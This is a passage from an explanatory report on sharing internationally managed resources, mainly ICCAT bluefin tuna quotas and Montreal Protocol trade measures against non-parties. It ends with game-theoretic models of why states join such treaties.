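| Tunisia | 3,000 | 7.4% | 3,509 | 7.2% |
| Türkiye | 2,600 | 6.4% | 3,094 | 6.4% |
| Libya | 2,548 | 6.3% | 2,950 | 6.1% |
| Algeria | 2,023 | 5.0% | 2,461 | 5.1% |
| Norway | 368 | 0.9% | 461 | 1.0% |
| United Kingdom | 63 | 0.2% | 231 | 0.5% |
| Panama | 0 | 0% | 55 | 0.1% |
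| Ten other members | 1,614 | 4.0% | 2,419 | 5.0% |
| Other amounts | 37 | 0.1% | 120 | 0.2% |
| Total | 40,570 | 100% | 48,403 | 100% |

In three years of negotiation, less than 2 per cent of the total moved from the seven largest holders to everyone else. The European Union's tonnage rose by 17 per cent. That was about 490 tonnes less than a proportional increase would have given it, but 700 tonnes more than it would have received under the South Korean formula. The reserve no longer existed, and a comparison with Panama's draft table suggests that its largest part, 194 tonnes, went to the European Union.

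Algeria Invest's *Bluefin tuna fishing* (2025) reported the Algerian government's announcement that the country had regained its historic share. Panama got 55 tonnes. Europêche, which represents the European fishing industry, called the deal bittersweet.

The members could agree on these shares because the stock had recovered enough to support a larger catch. If the total had fallen, each tonne for Panama or the United Kingdom would have meant a deeper cut for another member. The European Union has since said that it will accept no further reduction in its share, which will make the 2028 negotiations harder.

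The western table has a rule for changing totals built into it. Up to 2,413 tonnes, each member has a fixed percentage. Japan receives all of any increase between 2,413 and 2,660 tonnes, and above that a new set of percentages applies. This affects what each member wants the total to be:

| Member | At the formula's 2,568 tonnes | At the adopted 3,081.6 tonnes | Share of adopted total |
|---|---|---|---|
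| United States | 1,303 | 1,510 | 49.00% |
| Japan | 581 | 762 | 24.74% |
| Canada | 539 | 624 | 20.24% |
| Mexico | 134 | 171 | 5.56% |
| Bermuda (UK) | 5.5 | 7.1 | 0.23% |
| St Pierre and Miquelon (France) | 5.5 | 7.1 | 0.23% |

The United States and Canada gain nothing from an increase until the total passes 2,660 tonnes, so they had a particular reason to prefer a figure well above the scientific one.

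### Counting the catch and paying back the excess

Before the eastern season, each member submits a plan showing how it will divide its quota among its boats, and the other members can question the plan. In March 2026 one member asked why Albania planned to put more tuna into its fish farms than its quota allowed. Albania explained that the figure included live fish left over from 2025.

Members with boats in the western fishery must report each month's catch within 30 days of the month's end. ICCAT's secretariat has ten more days to circulate the figures. Members can then see how close the others are to their quotas while there is still time to object, although each government reports on its own fleet.

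A member that exceeds its quota in the west has the excess deducted from its next one. If Canada, with a quota of 624 tonnes, caught 650, it would start the following year with 598. The fleet would only have caught part of the next year's quota early. After two consecutive years of overcatch, ICCAT must recommend further measures. These may include restrictions on imports of the member's bluefin and a deduction of at least 125 per cent of the excess, so a member 20 tonnes over would lose at least 25. The first deduction is automatic, but the heavier penalties need a new decision by the members.

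Members may also carry over some of their unused quota to the next year. In the west, most may carry over up to 10 per cent of their initial quota, and the three smallest holders up to 100 per cent. The 2025 deal raised the eastern limit from 5 to 20 per cent. The chair had argued that states new to bluefin fishing would need time to learn how to catch it.

Deductions depend on agreement about what counts as catch. At the March 2026 meeting, the United States argued that it did not have to count bluefin caught by recreational anglers. The eastern rules state that such fish count against a quota. The western rules contain no such statement, but Japan replied that they did not exclude such fish either. The chair of the scientific committee confirmed that the formula's figures were based on the assumption that American recreational catches were included.

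The American reading has some basis in the text, but it would defeat the purpose of the limit. The western total is already at the highest level that the procedure treats as normal, and these recreational catches are large. According to ICCAT, the United States was still considering whether to change its domestic rules.

### A right to join, but not to a quota

Newcomers rely on Article 8 of the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement, which opens regional fisheries bodies to states with a "real interest" in the fishery. As the OECD points out, the treaty never defines the term, and some lawyers argue that it could include a general concern for conservation. The treaty also does not link real interest to a share of the catch.

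Article 10 tells members to agree, "as appropriate", on rights such as catch allocations, without telling them how. Article 11 lists what they should take into account when deciding what a new member receives:

- the state of the stock and how heavily fleets already fish it
- the interests and fishing practices of new and existing members
- what each has contributed to conservation and management
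- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stock
- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on marine life
- the interests of developing states in the region whose waters the stock enters

The list is open-ended and unranked. Under Articles 24 to 26, conservation rules must also not place a disproportionate burden on developing states, and these states should receive help with money, training and technology. None of this gives a developing state an automatic right to a quota on the high seas.

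A newcomer can therefore have a good claim to membership and receive almost none of the catch. Existing members have a reason to keep its share small, since a larger one would leave less for them. But if they offer too little, the newcomer may do better by staying outside, where the body's rules bind it less firmly.

ICCAT had given Namibia 50 tonnes, and that became the standard amount for others. Since 2026 Namibia, Mauritania, Panama and Senegal have had 55 tonnes each. Three of them immediately transferred their whole quota for the year, Mauritania to Türkiye and the other two to Morocco. Panama explained that 55 tonnes was too little to fish at a profit. Several members said that nobody had expected states to seek a quota only to transfer it. Still, even a small quota keeps a state in the allocation table when the members next bargain, and the 2025 draft started from existing quotas.

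Senegal kept its quota to cover bluefin that its boats catch by accident. In 2024, when it had no quota, a Senegalese vessel caught an exceptional amount of bluefin. Senegal punished the vessel's owner and gave most of the fish to charity. But it refused to have the catch deducted from its later quotas, arguing that a state without a quota can't exceed one. The European Union and the United States objected that states would then have no incentive to seek a quota. The panel could not agree whether the rule requiring such deductions applied.

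### Whose catch counts as history?

A state's catch history depends on how the other states count fish taken by foreign boats. For example, a distant state's fleet might catch 900 tonnes a year, 600 of them under licence in a coastal state's waters and 300 on the high seas, while the coastal state's boats catch 100 tonnes in its waters. The distant state has 90 per cent of the history if catch is counted by the boat's flag, but the coastal state has 70 per cent if it is counted by where the fish were caught.

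States with distant-water fleets want catches to count towards the flag state's share. They argue that their companies built the boats and took the risks, and often that their catch records made it possible to manage the stock. The coastal state replies that the law of the sea gives it sovereign rights over fish within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and that it sold only permission to fish for a season, not a lasting claim to the fish. If licensed catches create lasting rights for the fleet, a poor country that sold access because it could not afford its own boats will also get a smaller share of future catches.

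The coastal argument is stronger within the 200-mile zone, where the OECD notes that a regional body cannot restrict a coastal state's rights without that state's agreement. The argument is weaker as a basis for dividing a whole stock, because tuna caught in one state's waters may have been in another's a month earlier. It also doesn't settle how to divide the high seas catch.

In 1998 the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which covers the eastern Pacific, set a limit on each state's fishing capacity. Seto and colleagues record that it considered both the catch of each national fleet between 1985 and 1998 and the catch taken within each state's waters. The resolution did not specify a weight for either factor, so each state still had to negotiate its limit.

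### Other oceans, other designs

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has the simplest system. Its members agreed on percentages of the global total, so each quota rises and falls with that total. Members can then discuss the science without reopening the shares, though the percentages may come to fit the fishery badly. In a proposal the commission circulated (CCSBT, 2025), Indonesia asked for a partial reallocation to developing countries. From 2022 to 2026 it had to make up for overcatch, while some other members regularly left part of their quotas unused and carried it forward.

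The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission resolved in 2010 that criteria for dividing the catch should apply to its main species. Ten years later its members were still negotiating, and Seto and colleagues counted none of its stocks as allocated. A central disagreement is over who should get credit for catches by foreign fleets in coastal waters. The European Union wants at least part of it to go to the states whose boats caught the fish, while many coastal states want it for themselves. Meanwhile, the commission has used percentage cuts, as the Montreal Protocol did, which let members limit fishing before they had agreed how to divide the catch. In 2016 it told the members with the largest catches of yellowfin tuna by purse seine, a net that surrounds a school of fish, to reduce those catches by 15 per cent from their 2014 level.

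ICCAT has a total allowable catch for Atlantic yellowfin but no agreed national shares. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that its members failed again to agree on shares in November 2026, after 12 years in which the catch consistently exceeded the total. Without national quotas, it is hard to say which member overfished or whose next quota should shrink.

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, eight Pacific island countries including Kiribati and Papua New Guinea, limit fishing time instead of tonnes caught. Their waters hold much of the tuna in the western and central Pacific. Under their vessel day scheme, the countries set a total number of purse-seine fishing days for each year and divide them among themselves, using past fishing in each country's waters and estimates of how much tuna lives there. Each country then sells its days, mostly to foreign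 fleets, and can also trade them with the others.

For example, a country with 5,000 days might sell 3,000 to one foreign fleet and 2,000 to another. When those days run out, the boats must leave the country's waters or buy days from a neighbour. The scheme settles the argument over licensed catches in favour of the coastal states, since foreign boats use up days that belong to the country whose waters they fish. Governments can also check days more easily than catches, because a satellite tracker records where each boat was.

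Limiting fishing days, however, controls the catch less tightly than limiting tonnes. Skippers who pay for each day have an incentive to catch more in it, with larger boats or better fish-finding equipment. The scheme counts a day by a boat longer than 80 metres as a day and a half, which adjusts for size but not for skill or electronics. The island states must therefore cut the number of days over time to hold the catch steady. Their scheme does not cover the high seas, where the regional commission sets separate limits for each fleet.

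The eastern Pacific's limits are looser still. The commission there froze the size of each national fleet and closes the fishery for part of the year. Seto and colleagues call this a quasi-allocation because a state whose boats have more hold space can catch more on each open day. They found that total purse-seine effort was still rising.

### Consensus, votes and objections

A member that dislikes its quota may be able to block the decision or exempt itself, depending on the body's founding treaty.

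| Body | How members decide on quotas | What a dissenting member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin | Unanimity | Block the decision |
| ICCAT | Consensus in practice | Object within six months |
| Indian Ocean | Two-thirds vote if there is no consensus | Object within 120 days |
| Western and central Pacific | Consensus on allocation, though other matters can go to a vote | Block an allocation |
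| South Pacific | Three-quarters vote if there is no consensus | Object within 60 days, on limited grounds |

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, most fisheries treaties do not let a majority bind a member that voted against a measure. Where decisions require consensus, one member can delay everyone's quotas to get a larger one for itself, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to raise the total allowable catch. The western bluefin decision fits that pattern, although the public record doesn't show which members demanded what.

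An objection procedure lets the majority adopt a measure that some members oppose. At ICCAT, a member that objects in time is not bound by the measure, but the rest still are. The total catch may then exceed the limit. If ten members each have 10 tonnes of a 100-tonne total and one objects and takes 25, the combined catch is 115 even though the other nine comply. Those nine may then object as well, since they would be protecting fish for a competitor. States accept this weakness because many would not join a body that could outvote them on their own fishing industry.

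The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which manages jack mackerel and other non-tuna species, has made objecting much harder. Under its convention, a member can object only on the grounds that a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or other international law. The member must explain its reasons in detail and adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect to the decision and starts on the same date.

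A review panel, normally of three people, then examines the objection. The objecting member chooses one panellist, the commission's chair chooses another, and the two sides agree on the third. The panel has 45 days to report. If it finds discrimination and accepts the alternative as equivalent, that alternative binds the member. If it finds neither discrimination nor a conflict with the law, the member must carry out the original decision or begin formal dispute proceedings.

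The requirement of equivalence is hardest to meet when a state objects to its share of the catch. A state that objects to a rule on nets can propose a different net that protects as many young fish, but one that wants a larger quota has to show how it can catch more without pushing the combined catch over the total. It therefore needs an unused reserve or another member willing to give up part of its quota.

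## Trade measures against states outside the agreement

Fisheries quotas and the Montreal Protocol's limits bind only the states that join. Members can't set limits for an outsider, but they can decide what to buy from it and sell to it. A trade measure is a ban or condition on trade that members use to bring states into an agreement or to stop outsiders from undermining it.

### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

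Article 4 first covers trade in the chemicals, then goods and factories. The table gives the dates for the main CFCs and halons, mostly from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*.

| What parties must do | From | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties | January 1990 | Parties added later chemicals, with later dates |
| Ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties | January 1993 | The same |
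| Ban imports of listed products that contain them | May 1993 at the latest | One list, with six categories |
| Decide whether to ban imports of products made with them | Decision due by January 1994 | Parties decided against it in 1993 |
| Discourage exports of technology for making or using them | No separate date | Parties added later chemicals |
| Give no new subsidies or credit for exports that would help non-parties make them | No separate date | The same |

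The import ban closed the parties' markets to factories in non-parties. The export ban was a greater threat to countries without their own factories, because they would lose their whole supply at once while the parties phased out the chemicals.

The 1987 Protocol required only developing countries to stop exporting to non-parties, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Developed countries faced a milder rule: from 1993, their sales to non-parties counted as their own consumption. A hypothetical state with a production limit of 70 and a consumption limit of 60 could make 70, sell 10 to another party and comply, because its consumption would be 60. If it sold the same 10 to a non-party, its consumption would be 70. To comply and still make that sale, it would have to cut production to 60, leaving 50 for its own users. Exporters therefore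 had a reason to press their customers' governments to join. The parties later extended the export ban to developed countries but kept the counting rule.

Because the Protocol's limits leave out chemicals inside finished goods, a factory in a non-party could have filled refrigerators with CFCs and sold them to parties. The parties closed this gap with a product list, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex D* (1991), which they adopted at their meeting in Nairobi. It covers vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are part-made plastics. It leaves out personal and household belongings. A party that objected to the list in time did not have to apply it, much as a member of a fisheries body can exempt itself from a quota.

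The parties never drew up lists of products containing the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before the product bans could start.

The plan to cover goods made with the chemicals but not containing them was far more ambitious. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents, and food companies used CFCs for flash freezing. In 1993 the Protocol's expert panel reported that a laboratory could find traces in some products, at great expense, but that the solvents used in electronics left no detectable traces. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, the parties accepted that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep the question under review. Customs officers can enforce a rule about what a product contains much more easily than one about how it was made.

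Even so, exporters faced the possibility of such a ban from 1987 to 1993, while many governments were deciding whether to join. South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. It joined the protocol in 1992, a year before the parties dropped the idea of a ban. It is much harder to establish whether the trade measures caused many states to ratify.

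### An exception for outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if their annual meeting finds that the non-party fully complies with the Protocol's limits and trade bans. The non-party must also have submitted data to show this.

Colombia, an early case, had not yet joined when the export ban was about to begin, and it stood to lose its legal supply of CFCs from the parties. At their fourth meeting, the parties found that it was in full compliance and had reported its data to the meeting and the Secretariat. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, they exempted Colombia from the ban, which began on 1 January 1993, until the Protocol and its London amendment entered into force there.

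The exception became more useful as the parties amended the Protocol. Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, even if it has ratified the original treaty. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later exemptions for Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and for a group that included Bahrain, Bolivia and Kenya, all of which had yet to accept the Beijing amendment. These states were already complying with the limits they hadn't formally accepted, so cutting off their trade would not have helped protect the ozone layer.

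### What the bans were for

Negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the trade measures. Some believed the main aim was to get as many states as possible to join. Others thought the measures were meant to stop industry from moving to countries without limits, and that wider membership was a side effect.

The compliance exception fits the second account better. If the parties had wanted membership for its own sake, they would have had little reason to exempt a state that complied without joining. But a CFC factory can't escape the limits by moving to a state that keeps to them, even if that state hasn't joined. The counting rule fits the first account, since an exporter could avoid it by persuading the importing state to join.

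The OECD found very few recorded cases of factories relocating to escape the limits. This evidence is also inconclusive, because companies had almost nowhere left to go once nearly every state had joined, partly for the funding on offer.

The bans also did little to stop smuggling between parties. By 1997 illegal trade was an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. Developing countries could still buy CFCs legally and anyone could trade recycled ones, so smugglers labelled new chemicals as recycled or diverted shipments bound for lawful buyers. That year the parties agreed to require a licence for every import and export. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system, which would have extended the trade bans to members as a penalty.

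### Kigali's trade rules start in 2033

Once every state had ratified the Protocol and its first four amendments, the rules on trade with non-parties applied to almost no one. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that the Kigali Amendment on HFCs made them relevant again. According to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), the HFC limits entered into force on 1 January 2019, but the trade provisions do not start until 1 January 2033, and only if at least seventy parties have ratified. The amendment has 176 ratifications, which meets that condition.

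The 22 states still outside, which according to allAfrica include Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, can therefore buy HFCs from parties until the end of 2032. After that, a state without its own factories would have to ratify, prove that it complies or do without HFCs. The long delay weakens the threat for now, but this has mattered less than it might have because many states have ratified anyway.

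The Kigali Amendment's trade bans will be narrower than those in the original Protocol. Article 4 does not provide for a list of products containing HFCs, so parties will still be able to import HFC-filled air conditioners from non-parties. A state that exports cooling equipment therefore risks less by staying outside Kigali than it did by staying outside the original Protocol.

### Import bans on Atlantic tuna

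Before ICCAT's members could agree to stop buying a non-member's fish, they had to collect evidence against that state, name it and ask it to change.

Members of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a procedure for bluefin in 1994 and a year later named Belize, Honduras and Panama as states whose boats were undermining ICCAT's rules. In 1996 they reviewed trade data, boat sightings and port inspections, which indicated that the fishing had continued, according to NOAA (1997). ICCAT then told members to prohibit imports of Atlantic bluefin in any form from Belize and Honduras, and to keep inviting both countries to its meetings (ICCAT, 1996). The United States applied the ban from 20 August 1997, as NOAA's fisheries service announced (NMFS, 1997).

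Panama had until 1 January 1998 to show that it had changed its practices. The evidence against it came from paperwork at the market, so nobody had to catch its boats at sea. According to a second decision by ICCAT (1996), documents that accompanied bluefin shipments showed that Panama was still exporting significant amounts to Japan.

ICCAT (1999) recognised that Panama had become more cooperative and recommended lifting the ban on it, but the bans on Belize and Honduras remained. ICCAT (1999) also acted against Belize and Honduras over Atlantic swordfish, after import data showed that both were exporting large amounts of it. In 2000 ICCAT's members made a decision on unreported catches by large longliners, boats that trail lines carrying thousands of hooks. ICCAT (2002) lists Belize, Cambodia, Honduras and St Vincent and the Grenadines as the targets of that decision.

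After ICCAT's meetings in 2002 and 2003, the United States proposed to lift or impose bans on fish from six states, among them Georgia, Sierra Leone and landlocked Bolivia. The changes to the list suggest that some owners were registering their boats under new flags, a form of leakage that a ban on one country's fish cannot stop. NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures*, which contained the proposal, would also have barred fish from any boat on ICCAT's list of illegal vessels, because a boat stays on such a list even when its owner changes its flag.

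Belize, Honduras, Panama, St Vincent and Sierra Leone have all since joined ICCAT. Supporters of the bans would have hoped for this, but the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement was giving states other reasons to join at the same time. Membership also brings a chance of a quota. Panama, whose bluefin ICCAT's members had refused to buy in 1998, asked for 350 tonnes of bluefin in 2025.

ICCAT's members could also ban imports from one another. In 1996 they agreed to use such bans as a last resort against members that repeatedly overfished, according to NOAA (1996). In 1999 they applied this rule to Equatorial Guinea, a member, and banned imports of its bluefin. The Montreal Protocol's parties can threaten outsiders with broader trade measures, but they have been more reluctant to use such measures against each other.

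### Catch documents and port controls

A ban on one country's tuna works only if buyers can tell where the tuna came from. ICCAT's original bluefin document accompanied fish in international trade, so it was good at revealing exports to Japan but did not cover fish that a fleet sold at home. In 2008 ICCAT replaced it with a document that tracks fish from the catch onward, and it later moved the system online.

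Suppose a boat catches 20 tonnes of live bluefin and tows them to a farm for fattening. The catch document records the boat, its flag, the weight and the farm. When the farm sells the fish, it adds the new weight and the buyer. Officials validate the entries, and customs officers in the importing country refuse a shipment without a valid document. ICCAT can also add up the catches recorded for each flag and compare the total with that flag's quota.

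The weak point is the official who validates the document, since a government that tolerates overfishing may also tolerate false papers. Farming makes checks harder because the fish gain weight in the cage, so an inspector cannot simply compare the tonnes sold with the tonnes caught. But a forger's figures must agree with those of the farm, the exporter and the buyer, which is harder to arrange than misreporting a catch to one's own government.

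Port controls can stop fish before they reach a market. In 1998 ICCAT's members agreed to ban non-member boats that had committed a serious infringement from landing their catch or moving it to another ship, according to a list of ICCAT's measures by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. The FAO's Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, applies the idea worldwide. A foreign fishing boat must ask permission to enter port. If there is enough evidence of illegal fishing, the port state must refuse entry or refuse to let the boat land fish or refuel.

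A state can set conditions for foreign boats in its ports without the flag state's consent, because the ports are in its territory. On the high seas, a boat is normally subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction. Owners can still use a port with laxer rules, but the detour takes extra fuel and time.

### The European Union's own powers

ICCAT's bans were collective decisions. The European Union has also given itself the power to act alone, which matters because it is one of the world's largest markets for fish.

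An EU law in force since 2010 requires a catch certificate from the flag state for most imports of wild-caught sea fish. If a state fails to stop illegal fishing by its boats, the EU can warn it and eventually ban imports of its fish. The EU banned fish from Belize in March 2014, nearly twenty years after ICCAT first named the country.

A second law, from 2012, covers stocks that the Union shares with another country, and it can apply even when the fishing is legal. The Union can act if that country fails to cooperate in managing the stock and either adopts no adequate limits or sets its own limits without due regard for others, so that the combined catch could become unsustainable. It can then restrict imports of the shared fish and of species caught with it, and close Union ports to the boats involved. In 2025, during a long dispute over shares of north-east Atlantic mackerel, the Union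 revised the law to set out more fully what counts as a failure to cooperate and how it must deal with the country concerned.

Under Article 4, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can compare a non-party's figures with limits in a published timetable. The Union may have no such limit to apply when a shared fish stock has no agreed quotas. If scientists advise a total catch of 100 tonnes and the Union and its neighbour each take 60, the catch exceeds the advice by 20 tonnes, but the figures don't show who took the extra fish. The Union also judges its neighbour's conduct while claiming a share of the same stock.

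The Union first used the law in August 2013. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark outside the Union, had set themselves a much larger herring quota than their earlier agreed share. The Union banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel from the shared stocks and closed its ports to boats fishing for them. Denmark, though a Union member, then brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on the islands' behalf. The Union lifted the measures a year later and the two sides settled, so no WTO panel ruled on the law.

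### Do trade measures break trade law?

Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires each WTO member to treat goods from every other member as well as it treats the same goods from any other country. Article XI forbids most import and export bans. If a party to the Montreal Protocol buys CFCs from other parties but refuses them from a WTO member outside the Protocol, that member has an obvious complaint under both articles.

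The party would defend the ban under the exceptions in Article XX. It would first have to show that the ban fell within one of the listed categories, which include measures "necessary" to protect life or health, and measures to conserve an exhaustible natural resource alongside domestic limits on production or consumption. It would then have to show that it was not applying the ban as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

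Article 4 seems likely to pass these tests. The OECD lists several points in its favour, including its exemption for non-parties that comply, so parties do not discriminate on membership alone. The parties also limit their own production, as the conservation exception requires. The requirement that a measure be "necessary" would be harder to meet, because earlier trade panels had rejected measures when a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. An excluded state could have argued that financial aid was such an alternative.

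The lawfulness of Article 4 has not been tested in a trade dispute. By 1997 no party or non-party had brought one over the Protocol, and only 24 states, with a total of about 120 million people, remained outside it. The absence of disputes is weak evidence that Article 4 is lawful, because few governments would want to be seen attacking a treaty that protects the ozone layer, and most potential complainants had joined it.

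De Anzizu (2023) offers a more general defence in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a brief for the negotiations on a plastics treaty from the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group. De Anzizu argues that WTO rules allow such provisions if they mirror the rules between parties, but that otherwise they may count as discriminatory or protectionist. Article 4 met this condition only loosely in its early years, because parties could still sell CFCs to one another while refusing to buy them from non-parties. It is better defended on the grounds that everything the parties sold counted towards shrinking limits, and that a non-party willing to accept the same limits could trade on the same terms.

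The clearest guidance comes from disputes over measures that the United States took alone. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels found against its embargo on tuna caught by methods that killed dolphins, though neither report became binding. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body took a different approach to a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require boats to protect sea turtles. It accepted that the ban served a conservation purpose but found that the United States had applied it in a discriminatory way, partly by negotiating seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. The United States changed how it applied the ban and tried further to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban.

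That ruling helps collective measures such as ICCAT's, which followed years of requests to the states concerned. As a precaution, ICCAT's decision on Panama also stated that it did not affect members' rights and duties under other agreements. The European Union's 2012 law contains conditions that closely follow Article XX, including a requirement that the Union also restrict its own fleet. A complainant would probably challenge how the Union had applied the law in a particular case, as happened with the shrimp ban.

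### The charge of coercion

Strong states can use lawful trade measures to coerce weak ones. A country has little real freedom to refuse a treaty if refusing means losing its refrigerants or its export markets. By 1987 rich countries had caused most of the ozone damage, while many of the states they threatened with trade restrictions had hardly used CFCs.

Defenders of the bans can reply that a state's right to stay out of a treaty does not include a right to trade with its members. Without the bans, an outsider could profit by taking over the business the parties had given up. The Montreal Protocol also encouraged developing countries to join by giving them ten more years to meet its limits and, from 1990, money to cover their extra costs.

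This reply is less convincing for fisheries. A state outside the Montreal Protocol could calculate its limit from its own past use, prove that it was complying, as Colombia did, and keep its trade. A state outside ICCAT had no bluefin quota unless the members chose to give it one, so following the rules could mean catching no bluefin. The members asking for this restraint included the states whose fleets had done most to deplete the stock.

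## Economic models and statistical tests of why states joined

By 1997 most states had joined the Montreal Protocol. Some economists have tried to explain this by modelling the choice each government faced, and others have looked for evidence of that choice in production figures and ratification dates. Their results conflict, most sharply over whether the trade bans mattered.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

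Barrett asked which treaties would last if every state were free to join or leave. He called these treaties self-enforcing, meaning that no party would do better by leaving and no non-party would do better by joining.

Without trade measures, these conditions usually produce a very small treaty. The payoffs in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) show why. Each state can keep something worth 5, or contribute it and give every state 2, itself included. If three states contribute, each gets 6, which is more than the 5 it would get if none did. If one of them leaves, the other two would get only 4 each by contributing, so they stop, and the state that left gets 5 instead of 6. A fourth member would get 8, but it would get 11 by leaving, because the other three would still contribute.

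The stable treaty therefore has three members, no matter how many states there are. With ten states, each member gets 6 and each outsider gets 11, but each state would get 20 if all ten contributed.

### A game with ten states

In a model from 1997, Barrett argued that banning trade between parties and non-parties could change this result. Suppose there are ten equal states. Cutting pollution costs a state 4 and gives every state 1, itself included. Parties cut and non-parties do not. Each trade link broken between a party and a non-party costs both sides 0.5. If *k* other states have joined, the tenth compares two payoffs:

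- *Inside* = (*k* + 1) − 4 − 0.5 × (9 − *k*) = 1.5*k* − 7.5
- *Outside* = *k* − 0.5*k* = 0.5*k*

Joining changes its payoff by the difference, *k* − 7.5.

| Others inside | Payoff inside | Payoff outside | Change from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2 | −3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

With the trade ban, each of the ten states joins only if at least eight others have, a threshold called the tipping point. The two stable outcomes are then that no state joins or that all do. Without the ban, joining would leave a state 3 worse off whatever the others did. If the threat of a ban leads all ten to join, no trade link is broken.

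The trade ban works only if it causes large enough losses. If a state lost only 0.3 for each broken trade link, it would still lose 0.3 by joining the other nine, and the treaty would fail. Larger losses per link reduce the number of other states that must already be members before a state gains by joining, but never below five. A state that joins gives up its trade with every state still outside, so it gains only if most of its trading partners have already joined.

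Doubt about the others is a bigger obstacle. A state that thinks each of the other nine has an even chance of joining expects 4.5 of them to join. It expects to lose the same amount of trade whether it joins or not, so the ban doesn't affect its decision. Joining leaves it 3 worse off, just as it would without a ban. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same lesson from their own model, in which states impose tariffs on one another. When outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to a treaty achieves nothing if the gains from trade are too small. If the gains are large enough, it creates a choice between two stable outcomes, and the better one is riskier to aim for.

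They then tested this in a laboratory, where volunteers voted on whether to link the two issues. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. Under the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Groups attempted the link more often under the first rule, but under the second they succeeded more often and did better overall. Laboratory volunteers aren't governments, but the result suggests that a trade threat works best when it comes with a way to ensure that enough others will join.

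### Thresholds for entry into force

A treaty can provide that assurance by binding nobody until enough states have ratified it. Suppose the threshold in the ten-state game is eight. The first seven states to ratify risk nothing, because they don't yet have to cut pollution or break off trade. The eighth brings the treaty into force and gets 3, compared with nothing if it holds back. The last two then gain by joining, and once all ten have joined, none wants to leave.

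A threshold of five would be a mistake, because the five parties would each end up with −1.5 and a sixth state would lose 2.5 by joining them.

Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's threshold this way. Its requirement of two-thirds of world consumption fits the theory better than a count of states would, because the harm a trade ban does to an outsider depends on the size of the market that closes to it. The OECD reprints 1986 figures for 20 consumers of CFCs and halons. The United States used 32 per cent of their combined total and the European Community 30 per cent, so the two could not have brought the Protocol into force by themselves. With Japan they reached 73 per cent. If both the United States and the Community had stayed out, the Protocol could not have entered into force.

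Negotiators may have chosen two-thirds to protect early joiners from making cuts alone, without thinking about a tipping point. Some later thresholds fit the theory better than others. The early amendments needed only 20 ratifications, a small fraction of the parties by 1997. The Kigali Amendment has a separate threshold of 70 parties for its trade rules. In the ten-state game, delaying the trade rules in this way would save the first state to join from losing 4.5 in trade.

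### Fisheries: why staying outside can pay more

A state that joins the Montreal Protocol takes nothing from the existing parties, and because the parties ban trade with non-parties, each new member makes joining more attractive to the next state. In fisheries, the more states limit their catch, the more fish they leave for fleets that don't, which makes joining less attractive.

Bailey, Ishimura and colleagues (2012), in *Present and future allocation approaches for internationally shared fish stocks*, review how economists have modelled the sharing of fisheries between states. Economists typically calculate what each possible group of states could earn from a fishery, and then how the full group should divide its earnings. Under one rule, the Shapley value, a state's share depends on how much it adds to the earnings of the groups it could join. The Nash bargaining solution divides the payoff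 equally, because full cooperation would fail if any member left. Another rule, the nucleolus, does as much as possible for the least satisfied group.

No sharing rule can keep every state in an agreement if there is too little to divide. Suppose three states could earn 100 together, but any one of them could earn 40 by leaving while the other two continued to restrain their fleets. Keeping all three would take 120. In an early model of the Baltic Sea fishery, the states' earnings from leaving likewise added up to more than full cooperation was worth. Researchers then designed a sharing rule that started from what each state could earn as a free rider, and found that full cooperation could produce enough to satisfy everyone. Whether such an agreement can last therefore depends heavily on how the members divide the proceeds, and on estimates of fish stocks and prices that they may dispute.

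Agreement is harder when more states are involved. In models where states face the same choice year after year, the reward for not cooperating grows with the number of states. Bailey and colleagues describe finding an acceptable division among more than two states as overwhelmingly difficult, both in theory and in practice. Even two states can struggle to agree. Before 2003 the United States claimed 80 per cent of the Pacific hake catch and Canada claimed 30 per cent, and they eventually settled on 73.88 and 26.12 per cent.

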